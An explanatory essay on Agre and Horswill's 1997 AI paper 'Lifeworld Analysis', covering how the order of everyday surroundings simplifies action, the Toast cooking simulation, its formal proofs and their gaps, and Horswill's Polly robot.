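# Philip Agre and Ian Horswill's "Lifeworld Analysis" (1997)

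## What problem does the paper address, and what is a lifeworld?

*Lifeworld Analysis*, by Philip Agre and Ian Horswill, is an artificial intelligence paper about why everyday activity takes so little thought. It appeared in April 1997 in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, volume 6, pages 111 to 145. Agre was then in the communication department at the University of California, San Diego, and Horswill was in computer science at Northwestern University. They argue that everyday surroundings have an order, made up of tools, storage places and habits, that lets an agent act well with very simple machinery. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, whether a person, animal, robot or program. They also hold that one can describe this order mathematically and prove things about it, and they do so for the world of Toast, their program that simulates a short-order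 breakfast cook.

The paper is part of a dispute over planning, a technical term in artificial intelligence. In his doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) described the usual view that human activity is orderly because people construct and then execute plans, which are structures much like computer programs. Situated AI, a research movement that began in the 1980s, explains action more by an agent's ongoing interaction with its surroundings than by plans made in advance. Vera and Simon, in *Situated Action*, described the movement as "a whole congeries of closely related views" whose proponents doubt how much of human intelligence consists of manipulating symbols.

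### What had happened to the environment

If a creature or robot behaves well in an environment, part of the explanation must lie in the environment. Agre and Horswill call for a "positive theory" of the environment, an account of the particular structures that make adaptive behaviour adaptive. They thought two approaches failed to provide one. The first looks for every explanation of behaviour inside the agent. The second describes organism and surroundings as a single mechanism, in which the skin is no more interesting than any other boundary. Ecological psychology, which studies perception through an animal's relation to its surroundings, had resisted the first approach, but Agre and Horswill thought the field had not produced computational mechanisms as expressive as ordinary symbolic programming.

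Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had begun with a rich account of people's surroundings in *Administrative Behavior*, his 1947 book about organisations. He argued that people in organisations cannot make the fully rational choices that classical economics assumed. Organisations thrive anyway, because they give each member a structured environment in which limited decisions are good enough. Nobody can master every task, so organisations divide the labour. Set flows of information spare people from hunting for facts and judging their relevance. Hierarchy settles goals, and fixed procedures save employees from having to invent their own.

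By 1963, when Simon and Allen Newell were writing about problem solving by computer, most of this had gone. They had reduced the environment to the "task environment", the formal structure of choices and outcomes that a program searches. This is a good model of chess, because the game consists entirely of the position, the legal moves and their results, and a player loses nothing by working out a line mentally without moving the pieces. Agre (1997), in a chapter about his own years in the field, made the same point about logic. Proving a theorem in one's head is a different activity from proving it on paper, but the symbols in the head capture everything about the written ones that could affect the result. He added that such problems were also popular because computer vision and robotics were in a poor state, and puzzles let researchers start studying cognition without them.

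Actions in a kitchen can have uncertain outcomes. For example, a cook can believe that an egg is in the bowl when half of it has run down the counter. When outcomes are uncertain, it matters whether problem solving happens in the head or through interaction with the physical world. Agre and Horswill complain that Newell and Simon often left this unclear.

Agre and Horswill keep one idea from the older theory, the task environment, as a way of analysing tasks. A task environment contains only the differences that matter to a given agent, with its particular senses, actions and goals, so two robots with different hands face different task environments in the same room. Agre and Horswill drop the assumption that the agent reasons by searching through the choices, and they don't replace it with another mechanism. They want to analyse the activity first and then design the simplest machinery that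 can carry it out, whether or not that machinery plans.

Agre and Horswill distinguish embodiment from embedding. Embodiment covers what follows from having a body: finite resources, a limited view, and being in one place at a time. Embedding is the agent's structural relationship to its world, including its habitual paths, customary practices, connections to other agents, and position in a set of roles. A cook who starts work in an unfamiliar kitchen has the same body as before but has lost much of this embedding. The paper is mostly about embedding, particularly how agents maintain a relationship to the objects their tasks depend on.

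### Lifeworlds

Agre and Horswill define a lifeworld as an environment described in terms of the customary ways of structuring the activities that go on in it. The description includes the conventional uses of things and "loop invariants", a programming term for conditions that hold every time a repeated block of instructions starts again. A cook who always washes the pan after serving, for example, maintains the invariant that the kitchen has a clean pan at the start of each order.

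Agre and Horswill take the word "lifeworld" from phenomenological sociology, the study of the social world as people experience it, and cite *The Structures of the Life-World*, by Alfred Schutz and Thomas Luckmann. The philosopher Edmund Husserl had already made the concept well known, and Schutz tried to connect Husserl's philosophy to the social sciences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Schutz* traces his account of action back to Husserl's study of how consciousness experiences time. Agre and Horswill borrow a smaller part of this, the idea of a familiar world described in the terms that matter to a certain way of life, and ask what an agent doesn't have to compute because its world is familiar.

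Agre and Horswill's first example is a household with a cat. Cats and people share a physical environment but inhabit different lifeworlds, because the cupboards, the window sills, the upholstery and the space under a chair have a different significance for the cat than for its owner. Lifeworlds also differ between people with different trades. A kitchen is a different lifeworld for a chef than for a mechanic, though the two overlap.

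This is close to the psychologist James Gibson's idea of affordances, the opportunities for action that an environment offers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of an apple, which affords eating to most humans, even when they aren't hungry, but not to cats. In *The Theory of Affordances*, Gibson proposed what he called a radical hypothesis, that perhaps the layout of surfaces constitutes what they afford, so perceiving the surfaces means perceiving the affordances.

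Agre and Horswill disagree with Gibson on two points. Gibson believed that the perception of affordances is direct, while they believe that the process can be explained causally, as anyone building an agent needs to do. They also regard the categories of perception as cultural and emergent, whereas Gibson, on their reading, treated them as biological and innate. This second disagreement matters more for their purposes. For example, the dairy section of a grocery store usually runs along a wall because of custom, not human biology. Shoppers don't have to remember where a particular shop keeps the butter because they can recognise the dairy section from a distance and see the butter once the section is in view.

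Makers of everyday objects help in the same way by giving them shapes that show how they are used, as with handles and knobs. People can generally assume that two things are interchangeable if they look alike for all practical purposes. Ownership is harder to judge because it isn't visible, but people can infer it from custom. A visitor who sees a record player in somebody's house assumes it belongs to the householder unless there is reason to think otherwise.

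The paper's fullest example of an important property that nobody can see is sterility in a hospital. Everyone carries germs, so the problem is to stop infections from getting out of control. A hospital could monitor every patient constantly and treat each infection when it became severe, but that would be undesirable. It could send staff to find and disinfect contaminated objects, but they couldn't see which ones were contaminated. Instead, hospitals structure space and routine. Staff keep operating rooms more sterile than hallway floors. They wash, put on masks and gloves, sterilise critical instruments after use, and periodically disinfect everything else, whether or not it is dirty. A tongue depressor counts as clean in its paper wrapper and dirty in the bin, so a nurse can tell whether to use one by looking at where it is.

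Much of this work is unnecessary when people do it. Agre and Horswill remark that if a hospital had no patients for a while, its workers would go on washing their hands. Workers do a great deal of routine labour so that they never have to judge whether a particular object is safe at that moment. The arrangement also has a weakness, which Agre and Horswill do not discuss. People can rely on the wrapper only as long as everyone keeps to the practice. If someone put a used depressor back into a fresh wrapper, nobody further along could tell.

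### Keeping decisions apart

A decision is easier to make when it has no bearing on other decisions. If the way a cook breaks an egg could spoil the toast, the cook would have to think about toast while breaking eggs, and the number of possible clashes would grow quickly as dishes were added. Simon argued in 1970 that complex systems have to be "nearly decomposable", and his model was a building, whose walls limit how much activity in one room affects activity in the next. Gerald Sussman, who studied programs for stacking blocks, classified the ways the parts of a task interfere with each other, and a long tradition of planning research then asked how a program can construct plans despite the interference. Agre and Horswill describe their goal as complementary. They want to know how many tasks can in fact be decomposed, and under what conditions an agent can act without analysing the possible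 clashes. They call this decomposability the factorization of a lifeworld and list fourteen structures that contribute to it.

The simplest way people keep activities separate is to do them in different places, which can be as close together as two stretches of one countertop with a recipe on each. A cook standing at one stretch can decide what to do from what is there, without checking the decision against everything else in progress. Agre and Horswill call this only a general tendency, since a cook who uses up all the flour at one end of the counter leaves none for the other.

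Background maintenance is the habit of restocking the pantry and putting things back where they belong, without a particular goal in mind. It reduces searching, and the small puzzles that follow when a search fails, because the hammer or the open box of corn flakes turns up in the same few situations every time. Agre and Horswill say that this cuts down on "hassles", Agre's name for the small bits of trouble that recur in routine activity, such as cutlery slipping into the waste disposal during the washing-up. Agre recounts using the word as a graduate student, when he spent a couple of years writing down episodes from his own day in as much detail as he could remember. Like those notes, the list of structures consists of observations and examples, most of them easy to recognise. Agre and Horswill don't measure how common each structure is or how much it helps.

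Virtually all tools are resettable, which means that people can restore them to a state in which they can do everything they could do before. A cook resets a whisk by washing it, so the whisk does not constrain whether the cook beats eggs or mixes batter first. Most tools are also available again immediately after use. A screwdriver does not stay stuck to the screw it has just turned, so nobody has to schedule its use unless several people want it at the same time. All this assumes that people use the tools in the customary way and do not break them.

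Bowls, stove burners and clamps are exceptions. A bowl with batter standing in it can't hold anything else, and a clamp has to stay on until the glue dries. Tasks that use such objects can deadlock, meaning that each holds something the other needs and neither can continue. Computer scientists have methods for scheduling scarce resources, but households mostly own enough bowls that they don't need them. Agre and Horswill count such supplies as a structure of the lifeworld in their own right, because a cook who has enough of everything doesn't have to solve the scheduling problem. The problem returns when somebody cooks for more people than the kitchen is equipped for.

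An agent that knows an object's flow path doesn't need to keep a history of the object, because the agent can work out from the object's position what has to happen to it next and where it goes afterwards. For example, food goes from refrigerator to stove to table, parts move down an assembly line, and paperwork crosses an office from desk to desk. Some flow paths are deliberately designed, and others grow out of customs.

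Externalised state is the practice of leaving the record of a task in the positions and conditions of things. A cook need not remember breaking the eggs if he or she can see that they are broken. Agre and Horswill say this works only if the fact is readily perceptible, something draws the cook's attention to it on a suitable occasion, and the cook understands what it means for the task. Getting out all the ingredients for the evening and putting them in a customary place on the shelf also externalises state, because the row of packets serves as a list. Toast depends heavily on externalised state.

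Having a body also helps if the tasks are separate. Someone who can look in only one place and handle only one tool at a time will do tasks one after another, and will tend to continue with whatever is at hand. This is sensible when tasks rarely interfere with each other and an occasional look around is enough to show that something else needs attention. Agre and Horswill go further, claiming that activities with many interacting parts are rare and that people generally do them in settings specially designed or adapted for the purpose. Much of their argument depends on this claim, but their only evidence for it is the plausibility of their examples.

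### The flashlight in the car

If the world is this orderly, an agent can also represent it more simply. A conventional program might store a symbol such as FLASHLIGHT-13 with a set of facts about that object. Agre and Horswill propose that a driver instead thinks of "the-flashlight-I-keep-in-the-car", which describes the object by its role and its relationship to the driver. They call this indexical-functional or deictic representation. Linguists use "deictic" for words like "this" and "here", which refer to different things depending on who uses them and where. Agre had developed the idea with David Chapman in the 1980s, in connection with their game-playing program Pengi.

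The description works because the driver keeps the flashlight in a standard place, puts it back after use, uses it only for its intended purpose and keeps the batteries fresh. As a result, there is a light in the car whenever it breaks down at night, and the driver never has to plan for this before setting out. The flashlight's presence in the car is a loop invariant in the sense explained above, and the flashlight and the habits that keep it there belong to the driver's lifeworld.

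An agent that uses a name like FLASHLIGHT-13 still needs some way to connect the name to the right object. Agre observed that simulated worlds made of toy blocks used to hide this difficulty because each block had its name, "A" or "B", written on it, as if the agent's mental symbols were part of the material world. A description by role, such as "the-flashlight-I-keep-in-the-car", needs no such labels and still works when the object is replaced. A driver who buys a new flashlight and puts it in the old place has nothing to relearn. But once a passenger has borrowed the flashlight and left it in a tent, the description no longer picks out anything, and a driver who thought of the flashlight only in that way could not think about where it went.

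### Arranging the world in order to think

In all these examples, agents shape their surroundings in ways that make it easier to decide what to do. Agre and Horswill call this cognitive autopoiesis. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used "autopoiesis" for the way organisms act on their environments to provide the conditions for their own continued functioning, and the cognitive kind provides the conditions for an agent's own thinking. David Kirsh, whose work on the use of space they cite, distinguished actions that achieve a goal from actions that make thinking easier. Beating eggs and sweeping the floor achieve goals, while setting out the right number of eggs beforehand or opening the curtains to show the dust makes the next step easier to get right. One action can do both, as when someone boils water in a kettle that whistles when it is time to make the tea.

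Agre and Horswill sort the places where this happens into six "buffer zones" between an agent and the hazards of the wider world: the body, clothing and its pockets, temporary workspaces, private spaces such as a home or a desk, spaces shared with other people in lasting relationships, and public spaces. Someone repairing a bicycle on a patio lays out the parts in a pattern that has meaning only for that person and only until the job is over. A shared kitchen needs practices that several people keep up, such as telling someone when borrowing their things. Public spaces offer fewer guarantees, though they have signs and familiar layouts. Adults also use the zones for teaching, arranging them so that a small child cannot reach the cookie jar or open the cupboard with the roach spray. Other people can disrupt or destroy a person's arrangements, and Agre and Horswill say that a serious theory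 of activity would have to cover such conflicts too.

This part of the paper is informal, and none of the proofs depends on it, but it contains the paper's boldest remark. Agre and Horswill write that tracing the causes that led somebody to pour milk from a pitcher at a particular moment leads back and forth between the person and their customary surroundings, "almost as if these surroundings were an extension of one's mind". They say only "almost" and do not argue for anything stronger.

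Agre and Horswill deny that real lifeworlds allow anyone to live in a "100% 'reactive' mode", without significant computation, and they doubt that this would even be desirable. On their account, people do perform difficult reasoning, but against a large background of things that have stayed where they were and still work as they did yesterday.

The other limit of the analysis is its assumption that people use objects in customary ways. Agre and Horswill call this a plausible first approximation and then list exceptions. People pry open lids with the handle of a spoon, fish acorns out of an exhaust duct with a pen, and straighten a protruding bumper by driving the car into a concrete wall. In such cases, and also when a tool breaks or proves inadequate, physical properties that custom had made irrelevant matter again. A description of the kitchen that lists a spoon as something for stirring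 doesn't show that it can open a tin. Agre and Horswill conclude that people actively create the lifeworld as well as adapt to it, and they leave open for later research whether computational methods can model how people create it.

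## Why can the cooking program choose its next action from a table?

Every object in Toast's simulated kitchen has a type, such as egg, spoon or pan. All objects of one type share a fixed set of states and operations, so a spoon is never used to open a tin. An operation may require its objects to be in certain states, and it can change only those objects. Mixing pancake batter, for example, takes a clean spoon and leaves it dirty. Besides the cook, the stove acts by transferring heat, and customers act by placing orders. An order names a kind of food, so the cook can use any egg in the kitchen.

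Agre and Horswill printed the log of one run, in which Toast had to make an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, set the table, and then clean up. The log lists 52 actions, timed from 0 to 102. Toast begins by breaking an egg into a bowl, adding two more and beating them. At time 6 it starts melting butter in a pan. While the butter melts it puts bread in the toaster, and while the bread toasts it lays a knife, fork and spoon. It butters the toast, pours the omelette mixture into the pan at time 15, and starts on the pancake batter. At time 20, after adding the baking powder but before adding the milk, it stops to fold the omelette. It starts washing up at time 91, after the second pancake, and finishes by turning off three burners.

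Toast does this with a short loop, though it looks as if it had drawn up a schedule. On each tick, Toast chooses a material that is already cooking and looks up the action that will advance it to its next state. If the action needs tools, Toast picks objects of the right types. If they are all ready, it performs the action. Otherwise it picks one that isn't ready, looks up how to reset it, and does that instead. Agre and Horswill deliberately kept this description sketchy because they had written many versions of Toast with different control structures and wanted one theory to cover them.

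The run isn't especially quick. Toast puts the second pancake's pan on a burner only at time 58, after serving the first pancake, although the log shows no earlier use of that pan or burner. The program spends most of the time from 36 to 56 waiting. The proofs below show that the food eventually gets cooked, but not how quickly.

Agre and Horswill call the algorithm stateless because the agent stores no plans and no model of the kitchen. Apart from the table, which never changes during cooking, everything it uses to choose an action is in the kitchen. They credit statelessness with making Toast simple and fairly robust. If somebody dirties the whisk while the agent isn't looking, Toast finds a dirty whisk the next time it needs one and washes it. A program with a stored plan would first have to detect that the plan no longer fitted. Keeping several dishes apart without a memory takes further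 conventions, so it helps to start with a kitchen that has one egg and at most one whisk.

### Environments, policies and goals

"Lifeworld Analysis" defines an environment E as a pair (S, A), where S is the set of possible world states and A is the set of actions. An action is a function a: S → S, which takes each state to the state that follows. A policy is a function p: S → A, which gives an action for every state. The agent looks at the state, performs the action the policy gives, and repeats this in the new state. A goal G is a set of states. A policy solves the problem (E, G) if this process eventually reaches a state in G, and it solves the problem and halts if the process then stays in G.

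A policy describes what the agent does, and Agre and Horswill insist that it need not correspond to any data structure in the agent's head. They also define each action as a function, which makes it deterministic, with exactly one result for each state. This is a little surprising given their emphasis on uncertain outcomes. The definitions can't represent a half-spilt egg unless someone adds it as a further state and decides exactly when it occurs.

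Agre and Horswill build large environments out of small ones using two kinds of product. One small environment is a line of eight positions in which an agent can step forward, step back or stay put. A king's row and column on a chessboard each behave like this line, and the king can change both in one move by going diagonally. The king's world is a parallel product, in which every action consists of an action on each part. A car in an eight-by-eight grid of streets has the same 64 positions but can change only one coordinate at a time. Its world is a serial product, in which an action affects one part and leaves the other as it was. Parallel actions have the form a₁ × a₂, while serial actions have the form a₁ × i or i × a₂, where i is the identity action, which changes nothing.

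With a serial product, an agent that can solve each part can solve the whole. It works on either part until one reaches its goal, then works only on the other. With a parallel product, each action applies to both parts at once, so the agent may be unable to solve the whole even if it can solve each part. Agre and Horswill's example is a "flip-flop", an environment with two states, 0 and 1, and a single action that switches between them. A lamp with a push button works this way. Two lamps with separate buttons form a serial product, and an agent can set them in any combination. If the lamps share one button, they form a parallel product, and when both start off, pressing the button can never leave one on and the other off.

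The agent can't keep one problem solved while it works on another. Adding the identity action to each lamp fixes this, and the identity action also lets the king move in a straight line. A weaker condition is also enough, namely that each part has some action that always takes goal states to goal states.

Agre and Horswill therefore assume that the identity action is available for every material in every state, an assumption they call nontrivial. It is sometimes false in a kitchen, because a cook can leave a fresh egg alone while buttering toast, but an egg in a hot pan keeps cooking. In the proofs, the agent heats the egg one step at a time, whereas Toast's simulation treats burners as active objects. So the proofs apply to a cook who can always take the food off the heat in time, but they don't show that Toast will do so.

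The last piece of machinery is reduction, which lets the agent treat a complicated environment E′ as a simpler one, E. A projection π takes each state of E′ to a state of E, usually by ignoring details. It is what Agre and Horswill call a simple reduction if every action a of the simple environment has a counterpart a′ in the complicated one such that, for every state s′,

π(a′(s′)) = a(π(s′)).

Acting in the real kitchen and then simplifying its state gives the same result as simplifying the state first and then acting in the simple kitchen. So an agent that knows what to do in the simple kitchen can also work in the real one. It simplifies what it sees, finds the action for that simplified state, and performs the corresponding action in the real kitchen.

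The lemma that states this holds only if the goal also doesn't depend on anything the projection ignores, a condition that Agre and Horswill leave out. For example, a cook who wants the egg cooked and the kitchen light off can't rely on a simplified kitchen that leaves out the light. The goals in the paper's kitchen examples meet this condition.

### One egg

The states of each material in Toast form a single chain. Each state can lead to only one other state, and only one action leads there. Agre and Horswill give the chain for an egg as fresh, broken, beaten, cooked, burnt. If the only goal state is "cooked", every state of the egg is a goal state, a pregoal state (one with a goal state later in the chain), or a postgoal state (one that comes after all the goal states).

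| State of the egg | Kind of state | Action |
|---|---|---|
| fresh | pregoal | break |
| broken | pregoal | beat |
| beaten | pregoal | heat |
| cooked | goal | leave alone |
| burnt | postgoal | none helps |

The policy is to leave the egg alone if it is in a goal state and otherwise perform the only available action. This works from every state from which the problem can be solved. The cook has no alternatives to compare and needs to look ahead only to know whether the goal is still to come.

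Agre and Horswill show in Proposition 1 that every world with a single material of n states reduces to one standard chain, Cₙ. The chain's states are the numbers 1 to n, and each action either adds one or leaves the number unchanged. They prove this by numbering the material's states. For an egg, "cooked" becomes 4 in a chain of five. A slice of bread, which goes from fresh to toasted to buttered, becomes a chain of three with its goal at 3. Cooking an egg and making toast are then the same problem with different lengths and different names for the steps. The proof is easy because the definition of a material already excludes every choice. How much the result explains about a kitchen therefore depends on how much of the kitchen fits that definition.

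### One egg and a whisk

A whisk that cleaned itself after every use would have only one state, "ready", so the kitchen would still have five states after it was added. More generally, adding any number of one-state tools to an environment leaves its structure unchanged (Proposition 2).

An ordinary whisk is either clean or dirty, so including it turns five states into ten joint states. Each further tool with two states doubles the number again, and ten such tools give 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 joint states. A table could have a line for each, but it would poorly explain why cooking is easy.

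Agre and Horswill avoid it with a formal definition of a tool. An action is independent of an object if it never changes the object and has the same result whatever state the object is in. An action is focused on an object if it is independent of everything else. An object is a tool if it has a ready state that meets two conditions:

- From any state of the world, the agent can make the object ready using only actions focused on it.
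- Every action is either independent of the object, focused on it, or possible only when it is ready.

The whisk meets the conditions. Washing it affects nothing else, so washing is focused on the whisk. Breaking and heating the egg are independent of the whisk, while beating the egg requires a clean whisk and leaves it dirty. A mixing bowl full of batter fails the first condition because emptying it disturbs the batter. Toast classes bowls, pans and burners separately, as containers.

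Lemma 4 then removes the whisk from the problem. Its projection maps each of the five states with a clean whisk to the corresponding egg state and leaves the five with a dirty whisk unmapped. The policy is to wash the whisk if it is dirty and otherwise follow the egg's table. Starting with a fresh egg and a clean whisk, the cook breaks the egg, beats it, washes the whisk, heats the egg and stops. If the whisk starts dirty, the cook also washes it before breaking the egg. With ten tools, the cook needs five lines for the egg and one for each tool, instead of one for each of the 5,120 combined states.

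Toast washes tools less often than this policy would, because it washes a tool only when the next action requires it. In the published run, it had enough clean pans and spoons to leave all the washing until the end. It used the same spatula to fold and flip the omelette and then to flip both pancakes, and washed it only once, at time 94. Strictly, if flipping dirties a spatula but doesn't require a clean one, it breaks the second condition in the definition. This doesn't matter here, because a cook who washed the spatula every time would make the same breakfast more slowly.

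### What the proof leaves unsaid

Agre and Horswill write that simple reduction will be enough for their purposes, but they don't mention that the whisk requires more. A simple reduction needs one real action that does everything "beat" does. Beating an egg with a clean whisk leaves a beaten egg and a dirty whisk, a state with no counterpart in the five-state kitchen. The cook reaches a state that corresponds to "beaten" only after washing the whisk. Ignoring whether the whisk is clean wouldn't help, because no single action turns a broken egg and a dirty whisk into a beaten egg. The proof of Lemma 4 uses a broader kind of reduction, in which a short policy of several steps can stand in for one simple action.

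This matters because the broader kind generally needs a memory. Horswill proved the general result as Lemma 10 of his 1995 paper, *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment*. Halfway through a job, the agent may be in a state with no simple counterpart, so it can't look up what it was doing. Horswill adds a register, a small store that holds the name of the current job until the agent reaches a recognisable state again. Read literally, the lemma would give Toast a memory after all.

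Toast can do without the register because its contents would not change what the cook does in the unrecognisable states. If the whisk is dirty, the cook washes it next, whether the cook was beating eggs or about to heat them. The cook can then discard the register's contents, because once the whisk is clean, the cook can tell what comes next by looking at the egg. Agre and Horswill do not spell out this part of the argument, though their claim of statelessness depends on it. The argument would fail for a cake tin that has to be greased for one recipe and left dry for another, because the tin would have no single ready state and a cook holding a dirty one would need to know which cake was coming.

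The run also raises a difficulty that Agre and Horswill don't discuss. A fresh egg has more than one possible next action, since three eggs go into the omelette and a fourth goes into the pancake batter. The same is true of butter, because one pat in the run goes onto the toast, although the table of object types gives a pat only one change, from fresh to melted. The states of these objects form a chain only for a given recipe. Agre and Horswill partly acknowledge this when they describe the states of an egg "being scrambled".

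There are two ways to save the argument from this. The agent could look up the recipe and the state together, which makes the table longer but no harder to use. Or the batter could count as the material and the egg as something added to it. Pancake batter in Toast has its own chain, running from flour through sugar, baking powder, milk and egg to mixed, and once the milk is in, adding an egg is the only action that advances it. Either way, the cook can use the table to continue a recipe only after it is settled which dish the egg is for, and that depends on the customers' orders.

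### Deriving a simple robot from a complicated one

The formal model comes from Horswill's 1995 paper, where he used it to explain a working robot. His method starts with a general agent and changes it step by step into a specialised one. Each step simplifies the agent but preserves its behaviour as long as the environment satisfies a stated constraint. The specialised agent therefore works in every environment where the general agent works and all the constraints hold, and it may also work in others. The method pairs each constraint with the computation it makes unnecessary.

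The robot was Polly, which gave tours of the seventh floor of MIT's AI laboratory. To avoid obstacles, Polly had to turn towards whichever side had more free floor. In a standard solution, a program matches features such as edges between images from two cameras. It uses each feature's shift between the images to calculate its distance, then works out which parts of the floor are empty. This takes a lot of computation, and the laboratory's carpet looked blank from a distance, leaving no features to match. The program could fill in the blank area with a flat surface, but then this supposedly general method would also depend on an assumption about floors.

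Polly used one camera. Its program started at the bottom of each column of the image and moved up until it met a textured pixel. The blank pixels below were carpet, and the tallest stretch of carpet showed where the most room was. Horswill derived this from the stereo method in three steps:

- The robot only compares distances, so any quantity that increases with distance can replace a measurement in metres.
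- If all obstacles rest on a flat floor, the height of an object's base in the image is such a quantity.
- If the carpet has no visible texture and the obstacles do, a texture detector can replace a general obstacle detector.

In a building with a patterned carpet of a distinctive colour, only the last step fails. A designer could replace the texture detector with a colour detector and keep the rest.

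Horswill (1993), in *Polly*, reported that the robot processed a new image every 66 milliseconds, used fewer than a thousand lines of code apart from device drivers and data, and had run for hundreds of hours. It failed mostly in ways one would expect from the constraints. It braked for reflections of the ceiling lights on the shiny ninth floor, and for strong shadows and boundaries between carpets of different colours, because these all put edges on a floor that was supposed to have none. In some places at Brown University, the edge between floor and wall was too faint for it to detect.

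Polly is better evidence for the method than Toast's breakfast, because Agre and Horswill wrote the simulated kitchen themselves and gave its objects the properties the program needs, whereas the carpets at MIT and Brown weren't chosen to suit Polly. Still, Horswill said he had used the method mainly to analyse agents after building them. He rarely understood his sensors and surroundings well enough for a first design to be robust, and he thought constraints on an environment were theories that needed testing.

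Horswill analysed Polly's choice of route in the same way. The corridors on the seventh floor formed a grid of four by two intersections, which is a serial product like the streets in the car example. Polly could therefore compare its coordinates with those of its destination and reduce either difference first, whereas a general robot would plan a path through the building. If the network of corridors were more complicated, a designer could add a planner to choose the route and keep the simple rule for following each corridor.

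In a corridor between intersections, Polly's next action depended on whether it was going north or south, just as the cook's next step halfway through a job depends on the job. By Lemma 10, the robot therefore needed a register. Horswill found that the direction Polly was facing already served as one. Turning north stored "north" in the register, and that information stayed there as long as the robot faced north.

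## How does the program keep track of several dishes without a memory?

A dozen eggs with five states each have 5¹² = 244,140,625 joint states. Toast's table needs only the five rows for one egg, because at each step the program treats one real egg as "the egg" and ignores the other eleven. Keeping to that choice is hard, because a cook who breaks an egg and looks away has to come back to an egg that needs beating, and Toast has no memory to record which one it was.

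### Choosing which egg is "the egg"

Agre and Horswill call such a choice a binding. A binding is a projection that copies some components of the kitchen's state and drops the rest, and it must also be a simple reduction. Suppose three eggs are in the states (broken, fresh, cooked) and the cook binds the second. The simplified state is "fresh", and the table gives the action "break". Putting the result back in second place gives (broken, broken, cooked), so the action has changed only the chosen egg. If the cook can bind any of the eggs in this way, the kitchen is "uniformly reducible" to the kitchen with one egg.

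Any egg will do for an order, so Agre and Horswill define an existential goal, which holds in every state where at least one egg is cooked:

∃G = the union of π⁻¹(G) over all bindings π.

The goal of having a cooked egg stays satisfied once one egg is cooked, so it can't represent a second order for the same dish. In the published run, each goal also specifies a plate, so the first pancake doesn't satisfy both pancake goals. Toast makes one pancake for plate 3 and another for plate 2.

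A cook who always worked on the same egg would be stuck if that egg burnt. The cook instead needs a binding map, a function that takes the current state of the kitchen and returns a binding, which here is a choice of egg. The cook applies it again at every step. The simplest binding map chooses the leftmost egg that the cook can still bring to the goal. By Proposition 3, this solves the problem whenever such an egg exists.

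Suppose a row has four eggs: burnt, fresh, broken, fresh. The cook skips the first and breaks the second. The second is still the leftmost unfinished egg, so the cook keeps picking it until it is cooked. Eggs never go backwards along their chain and the cook touches no other egg, so no egg further left can become unfinished and make the cook switch too early. The proof assumes a fixed set of eggs. If a helper put a fresh egg at the left end of the row after every step, the cook would break each new one and never cook any.

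Any fixed order would work as well as left to right. Without one, Agre and Horswill warn, the cook might start an infinite number of eggs and finish none. This can't happen with only a dozen eggs. Each egg is broken, beaten and then cooked, so a cook who chose badly could spend 24 steps breaking and beating all twelve, but would then have to cook one on the 25th. A cook who works from left to right serves the first egg after three steps. Leaving out the washing-up, both cooks finish the dozen after 36 steps.

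The same method works for tools. A cook who always picks the leftmost clean whisk doesn't have to wash one until the clean ones run out, so the earlier argument about resetting tools is unnecessary.

### Letting the kitchen hold the choice

If the cook gave every egg a name in the style of FLASHLIGHT-13, the cook's visual system would have to notice whenever an egg changed. Agre and Horswill doubt that people can keep track of so much. They cite experiments by Ballard and colleagues in which people preferred to look at a scene again rather than memorise it, and missed changes that happened while their eyes were moving.

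Looking at an egg is already a way of choosing it. If d is the direction of gaze, the binding map is

π_gaze(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, d) = s_d.

The program's gaze records which object it has chosen, just as Polly's heading recorded its direction of travel. But the program can look at only one object at a time. A cook who looks from the egg to the whisk and back needs a way to return to the same egg, or at least to an equally suitable one.

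Toast therefore relies on conventions. In the original version, an egg was in use if it was no longer in its starting state, so a broken egg was one that the cook had started using. Agre and Horswill's formula for this in the journal mistakenly selects the egg "in an unbroken state", the opposite of what their preceding sentence describes. A program that followed the formula literally would stop using each egg as soon as it had cracked it. The formula makes sense if "unbroken" is read as "broken".

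A later version used location to distinguish the eggs in use from the idle ones. Eggs in use were on the counter or in the frying pan, and idle eggs stayed in the refrigerator. The cook could face the workspace and take any egg in view, because the idle ones were out of sight. This convention also works for objects that look the same before and after the cook starts using them, but it fails if somebody leaves the egg box on the counter.

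Neither convention covers the decision to start an egg. When every egg is whole and in the refrigerator, nothing in the kitchen shows that a customer is waiting. Agre and Horswill say that Toast manages a changing set of orders, but they don't model where it keeps them. A restaurant could pin up order slips, which would keep this information in the world too.

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, found experimental evidence that marks in the environment can replace some of an agent's internal memory. They trained programs to find a goal on a grid by trial and error. A program that could see the shortest path marked out, and had 16 adjustable numbers for each action, earned more reward than one with 64 numbers and no marked path.

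### Taking turns

To cook different dishes together, the cook has to switch between them. Agre and Horswill define an interleaving as a rule that selects which of two policies acts next, based on the state of the kitchen. An interleaving is fair if, from any state, both policies get a turn within a finite number of steps. Finished dishes need no more turns, so in practice this condition matters only for unfinished ones. Two bindings are independent if they share no objects.

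Lemma 7 states that if two policies each reach their goal and halt, their bindings are independent, and the interleaving is fair, then the interleaved policy reaches both goals and halts. This is because work on one dish doesn't change the other dish's objects, so each dish goes through the same states in the same order as it would alone, with some pauses. Fairness guarantees that no pause lasts forever. If both dishes use the same policy, as with two eggs, the cook can keep that policy and switch only the binding. The part of the program that looks up actions doesn't depend on how many eggs there are.

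Agre and Horswill apply this to a cook with two workspaces, each with its own egg and tools. The full state is (s₀, s₁, d), where d is the workspace the cook is facing, 0 or 1. The binding map returns s_d, the contents of that workspace. The cook breaks the egg in front, turns round and breaks the other, then turns back and beats the first. Two fresh eggs take six cooking steps and five turns. By Proposition 4, any fair interleaving of cooking and turning will finish both eggs. The cook can't keep turning without cooking, because two turns in a row would restore the state before them, and the same rule would then make the cook turn forever, which wouldn't be fair.

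The interleaving may depend on the state of the whole kitchen, including the workspace behind the cook's back, a problem Agre and Horswill don't discuss. A cook who follows a fixed rule and acts only on what is in front can't alternate after every step. After breaking the left egg, the cook should turn away from it. On returning, the cook should beat the egg, but it looks the same as before, so the rule makes the cook turn away again. The cook could avoid this by glancing over a shoulder, deciding at random, or finishing one egg before turning to the other. Heating also helps, because food left on a burner will have changed when the cook returns.

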